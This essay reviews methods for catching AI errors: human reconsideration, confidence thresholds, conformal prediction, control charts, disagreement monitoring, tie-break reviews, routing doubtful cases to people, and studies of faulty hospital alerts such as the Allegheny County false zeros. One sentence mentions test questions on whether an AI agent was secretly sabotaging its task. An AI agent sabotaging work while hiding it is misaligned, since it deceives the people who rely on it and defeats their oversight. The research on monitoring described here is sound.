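This d′ isn't directly comparable with those of Skitka's students or Festor's doctors, which cover every recommendation, including the ones people agreed with from the start. Initial disagreement is itself a sign of error, since Berger's figures imply that people initially disagreed with about 57% of the AI's wrong answers and 27% of its right ones. If they accepted every answer they already agreed with, they rejected about 45% of all the wrong answers and 18% of all the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.8.

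But someone who always kept their own answer would also have scored about 0.8. Reconsidering seems to have changed how often people objected more than how well they chose when to object. The calculation is rough, because it combines very different tasks. In four of the datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people switched.

### Checking one answer at a time

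Many models attach a confidence to each answer, and the simplest detector sends every answer with confidence below some threshold to a person. This works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. If a model is right 66% of the time and assigns 66% confidence to every answer, its confidence matches its overall accuracy but can't help identify which answers are wrong.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much a good confidence signal helps. They showed 110 people three-second animations of moving dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. People answered, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own answers. The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured this by the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher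 confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 (no information) | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the AI's confidence carried no information, people did about as well as if they had accepted every answer. When its confidence was a nearly perfect signal of error, they did much better than they or the AI could alone, even when the AI was right only 55% of the time. People can therefore use a good error signal. But the participants saw the right answer after each of 100 trials, which made it easier to learn to use the signal, and few real models have a signal that good.

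A model can also be confident about a case unlike anything in its training data. To detect such cases, engineers describe each training case as a list of numbers, such as age, pulse and blood pressure, and calculate the average and standard deviation of each. They then measure how far a new case lies from those averages:

distance² = the sum of ((value − training average) ÷ training standard deviation)²

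More refined versions allow for measurements that tend to rise and fall together. Engineers might flag any case that lies further out than 99% of the training cases. In a system trained on adults, this would flag a baby's pulse and blood pressure, but not an ordinary patient for whom the model recommends the wrong drug.

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with known diagnoses whose records were not used to train its model. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the model did badly. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.7. For a new patient, the set then includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.7 or less, meaning a probability of at least 30%.

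If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 85%, the set contains only pneumonia. If it gives pneumonia 45% and heart failure 40%, the set contains both, and the doctor can see that she needs to investigate further. On average, the sets will include the right diagnosis for at least 90% of patients, however poor the model is, although a poor model produces larger sets.

This guarantee holds only if the new patients come from the same population as the 99. It is also only an average, so the sets could be right for nearly all common cases and wrong for most rare ones. The guarantee no longer holds if a new scanner or a faulty database changes the data, which is when the doctor most needs a warning.

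### Which checks would have caught the Allegheny zeros

None of these checks on individual cases would have caught the fault in Allegheny County, where database queries returned zeros in place of families' records. Many families have few records, so a false zero looks ordinary. It becomes noticeable only when someone counts the zeros across many families.

| Method | Would it have caught the false zeros? |
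|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | No, because the tool would have scored the family in the usual way |
| Distance from the training data | Probably not, because a family with few records is not unusual |
| Conformal prediction | No, because the sets would have relied on the same false inputs |
| Check on input data | Yes, by comparing the share of zeros with the share in older records |
| Control chart of flags | Yes, if the expected number came from older records |
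| Control chart of prediction errors | Only slowly, because foster-care outcomes take up to two years |

Fogliato and colleagues made the input comparison retrospectively. For the six yes-or-no inputs with the most mismatches, they compared how often the live system had recorded a zero with how often the recalculated value was zero. They also found harmless mismatches, such as when staff had later identified a different adult as the alleged perpetrator. An automatic check would have to allow some of these.

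Such a check could have detected the fault quickly. Suppose the true value of some input is zero for 60% of families, and the fault raises the share of recorded zeros to 80%. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm would have an 80% chance of detecting the change after about 33 calls. The hotline handled that many in about two days, judging by the number of calls in the researchers' main analysis.

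The number of flags could also have revealed the fault. With correct inputs, the tool would have flagged 26% of those calls as mandatory screen-ins, but it flagged only 8.5%. If the county had first run the tool on old calls to find out how many flags to expect, a few dozen new calls would have been enough to show that something was wrong. A single screener didn't know the expected rate and could see only whether the call in front of her had a flag.

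### Working out that an AI is failing

A control chart plots a count or a rate over time and raises an alarm when the value crosses set limits, often three standard deviations from the average. For counts of separate events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average. An alert that normally fires 80 times a month would therefore have limits of about 53 and 107.

To chart an AI's error rate, someone has to find out the right answers, usually by auditing a sample of cases. In this example, the AI has a promised accuracy of 96%, like the one in the heart-sound experiment, and an alarm goes off if ten audited cases contain four or more errors. The table shows how often the alarm would go off at different levels of actual accuracy.

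| AI's true accuracy | Chance of four or more errors in ten cases |
|---|---|
| 96% | Less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 50% | 83% |

A ten-case audit usually catches a collapse in accuracy but almost always misses a fall to 90%, which means two and a half times as many errors as promised. Smaller declines take more cases to detect. With 100 cases and an alarm at nine errors, the hospital would catch a fall to 90% about two-thirds of the time and have a false alarm in about 2% of audits.

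Often nobody knows the right answers soon enough for an audit. The hospital can instead count how often people disagree with the AI. If there are two possible answers, and the person and the AI make their errors independently, then:

disagreement rate = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × a

Here p is the person's accuracy and a is the AI's. If people are 75% accurate and the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, disagreement rises from 30% to 50%. Detecting that rise doesn't require knowing who was right in any case. It takes about 35 cases, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real fall.

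The number of cases needed depends heavily on how accurate the people are. About ten are enough if they are 95% accurate, but it takes about 240 if they are 60% accurate. Someone who tosses a coin will disagree with the AI half the time however accurate it is, so her disagreements give no information about its accuracy. Gradual declines are also hard to detect this way. With people who are 75% accurate, detecting a fall in the AI's accuracy from 90% to 80% takes about 530 cases.

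More disagreement doesn't show whether the AI or the doctor has got worse. To find out, the hospital would need to audit some of the disputed cases, or check whether one doctor or all of them had started to disagree with the AI more often. The doctors must also record their answers before they see the AI's. Otherwise some will adopt its mistakes, and those disagreements won't be counted.

Human and AI errors are also seldom fully independent. Berger's figures imply that unaided people were right in about 73% of the cases the AI got right but only 57% of those it got wrong. If an AI starts failing mainly on cases that people also find difficult, disagreement will rise by less than the formula predicts.

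### Asking a second person to break the tie

Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which people never see the AI's answer. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method by pairing the recorded answers of people who had worked without advice.

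Across the ten datasets, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice (plausible range 3.7 to 5.3). It was more accurate in every dataset, though by only 0.2 points in one of them. It required a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

When the AI was right, the tie-break method was 10.4 points more accurate than giving people advice, but when the AI was wrong, it was 11.9 points less accurate. The average obscures this weakness, which matters a great deal for catching errors. If those differences stayed the same as the AI's accuracy changed, ordinary advice would be more accurate than the tie-break method once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%.

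Berger and colleagues attribute the overall gain to two faults in how people take advice. People don't distinguish right advice from wrong well enough, and they don't follow advice often enough. Their figures suggest that the second fault matters more. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements when it was right and in 53% when it was wrong. Their ability to tell the two apart (a d′ of about 0.5) was hardly better than that of people who received advice (0.4). But tie-breakers sided with the AI much more often than those people did, which helped because the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements.

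On these averages, accepting every answer from the AI would have been about as accurate as using the tie-break method, with both right about 77% of the time. The tie-break method did better than the AI in some datasets and worse in others.

Compared with receiving advice, people gained between 5.6 and 17 points when the tie-breaker was one of the best performers, but lost between one and three points when the tie-breaker was one of the worst. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors make the initial judgements and reserve its best specialists for disputes. The method did worst on fake hotel reviews, which people could identify only 51% of the time. Three versions of AI advice with explanations did better than the method on this task.

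Separate judgements also prevent an AI's recommendation from changing how much evidence people require. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a particular theme was present in a set of 16 words. People who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence than people without AI to say the theme was there, but were not significantly better at telling real themes from false ones. This shift was as large among participants who knew more about such puzzles as among the others. People who could explore the evidence with an AI's help, but saw no recommendation, needed about as much evidence as those without AI.

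A rise in the number of ties could also be a sign that the AI has become less accurate. With the same 75% accurate people as before and independent errors, the tie-break method would be right 90% of the time if the AI was 90% accurate. If the AI's accuracy fell to 50%, the method would be right 75% of the time, no better than one person alone. But the share of cases needing a tie-breaker would rise from 30% to 50%, and the specialists settling them would probably notice the extra work.

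### Sending doubtful cases to people

A cheaper approach is to involve people only when the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on questions about general knowledge, science, long documents and deception. The researchers put each question to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, 20 times, took its most common answer and averaged the confidence it gave. More than 420 members of the public supplied the human answers.

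The researchers used 40% of the questions to measure how often answers at each level of confidence were right, and to choose the thresholds. On the remaining 952 questions, the majority answer from people could replace the AI's low-confidence answers. The most successful rules also used people's confidence.

The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the questions and people on 49.9%. Routing raised the AI's score to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions. The study was far too small to show that a gain of that size was real.

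A larger gain was possible, though not a huge one. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect router would have scored about 78%. But the questions the AI was least confident about were mostly hard for people too. On these, unaided people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%.

Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their score on these hard questions to 38.3%. Most of the improvement came on questions where the AI's own answer was right, with scores rising by 17.4 points. Scores rose by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, which could be due to chance. Experts might have done much better, since many of the questions required specialist knowledge.

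Simple routing depends only on how likely the AI is to be wrong, while a method called learning to defer also takes into account how likely the person is to be right. If an AI has 60% confidence in its reading of a scan, but doctors misread most scans of that type, the AI keeps the case. If it has 85% confidence on a different type of scan that doctors nearly always read correctly, a doctor gets the case. Fogliato and colleagues cite an early medical study in which a related method divided cases between an algorithm and people, and the diagnoses were more accurate than either could make alone.

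Xu and colleagues caution that researchers have mostly tested such methods on narrow prediction tasks with fairly weak AI. Learning to defer also needs a record of how well doctors do on each type of case. That record can go out of date as doctors gain experience or get used to leaving the easy cases to the machine.

### Where formal detection fails

No confidence threshold will catch errors that the AI makes with high confidence. On Xu's questions about deception, for example, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some of these questions were about whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task. People noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. People could therefore help with these questions, but the router had no way to identify which ones to send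 to them.

Detectors also can't use facts that are missing from their data. No check on Allegheny County's database could have used what a caller had just told the hotline. A nurse can see that a patient has turned grey, but a detector can use this only if somebody records it.

Some faults don't look like anomalies because the system has always had them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital suicide-risk alert that responds to old diagnoses on the patient's problem list, such as depression, rather than to the reason for the current admission. The alert may fire at a steady rate, in which case a control chart would not show the fault.

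Another problem is alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms because so many are false. According to *Why do users override alerts?*, clinicians do not accept or act on about 90% of the alerts from hospital decision-support systems, sometimes for good reasons such as poor timing. An error detector adds more alerts, and if errors are rare, most of its alerts will be false, as were most of the person's objections in the base-rate example. Each alert is itself a recommendation, so someone has to judge whether to believe it.

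### People and control charts on the same faults

Few studies compare people and detectors on the same errors. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues came closest in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (2017), where they examined five years of records for 226 alert rules at a hospital in Oregon. These were simple rules, such as a reminder for doctors to give a flu vaccine before discharging a patient.

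An expert looked at graphs of how often each rule had fired and picked out 21 that seemed suspicious. After investigating, the researchers confirmed four as faults, dismissed eight and could not classify the other nine. They also applied control charts to the 154 rules with a steady enough history.

| Faulty alert | What happened | Did users or analysts notice? | Did the control chart flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
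| Ordering the blood thinner enoxaparin | Fell from at least 60 a month to fewer than 10 | No | Yes |
| Flu vaccine before discharge | Silent for two flu seasons | No | No |
| Missing height for cancer patients | Fell to zero | No | Yes |
| Drugs for coronary artery disease | At least doubled from about 200 a month | No | Yes |

The staff missed all four faults and the charts caught three, but an expert found all four by looking at a graph, so the results don't quite show that machines outperform people. Doctors and nurses saw individual alerts, and it is hard to notice an alert that fails to appear. The comparison also favours the graphs and charts, because a fault that users reported and staff fixed within days would barely show up in monthly counts.

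Of the 19 rules that the expert had found suspicious and the charts could assess, the charts flagged 18. They also flagged 44 rules that had looked normal to the expert, so only 29% of the flagged rules had looked suspicious. Measured against the expert's opinion, the charts' d′ was about 2.1. The researchers did not investigate the 44 rules, so nobody knows how many were faulty.

A statistical method that allows for seasonal patterns might have caught the problem with the flu alert. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes a comparison in which six statistical methods all identified known malfunctions in four decision-support systems, but faults that nobody knows about are harder to find.

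Many hospitals still rely on people to report such problems. A clinical computing team member interviewed for *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, a study of an Australian health district, said "you don't have anything that can alert you". *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a Boston hospital's alert for monitoring thyroid function in patients taking the heart drug amiodarone. The alert stopped working when another system changed the drug's internal code. Researchers found the first of four faults at that hospital by chance during a demonstration, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected*.

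People do notice faults that produce wrong alerts instead of silence. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group where clinicians could type a reason when they overrode an alert. A student researcher happened to read some of these comments and saw that many were furious. One alert recommended beta blockers, a type of heart drug, for patients who were already taking one. One clinician wrote "you are stupid", and another wrote "He is on beta blocker!"

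The researchers checked the 120 rules that had received at least ten comments and found that 62 were broken and 13 more needed improvement. One rule warned of low potassium whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. Fixing it cut alerts from 977 a week to 474. Clinicians had recognised the fault by comparing the alert with the patient's results, but their comments had gone into a database that nobody routinely read.

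Aaron and colleagues then tested whether a computer could use the comments to find the faulty rules. How often people commented predicted faults no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49. A list of angry words and punctuation scored 0.72, and a program trained on a sample of comments scored 0.74. Of the 20 rules with the largest share of angry comments, 16 were faulty, compared with about 12 in a random selection of 20.

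This method could find rules that had been broken from the start, which methods based on changes in firing rates would miss, but it could not find alerts that had stopped firing, because nobody can complain about an alert they never see. Partners HealthCare now sends the team that maintains the alerts a daily email with every override comment, with the cranky ones highlighted.
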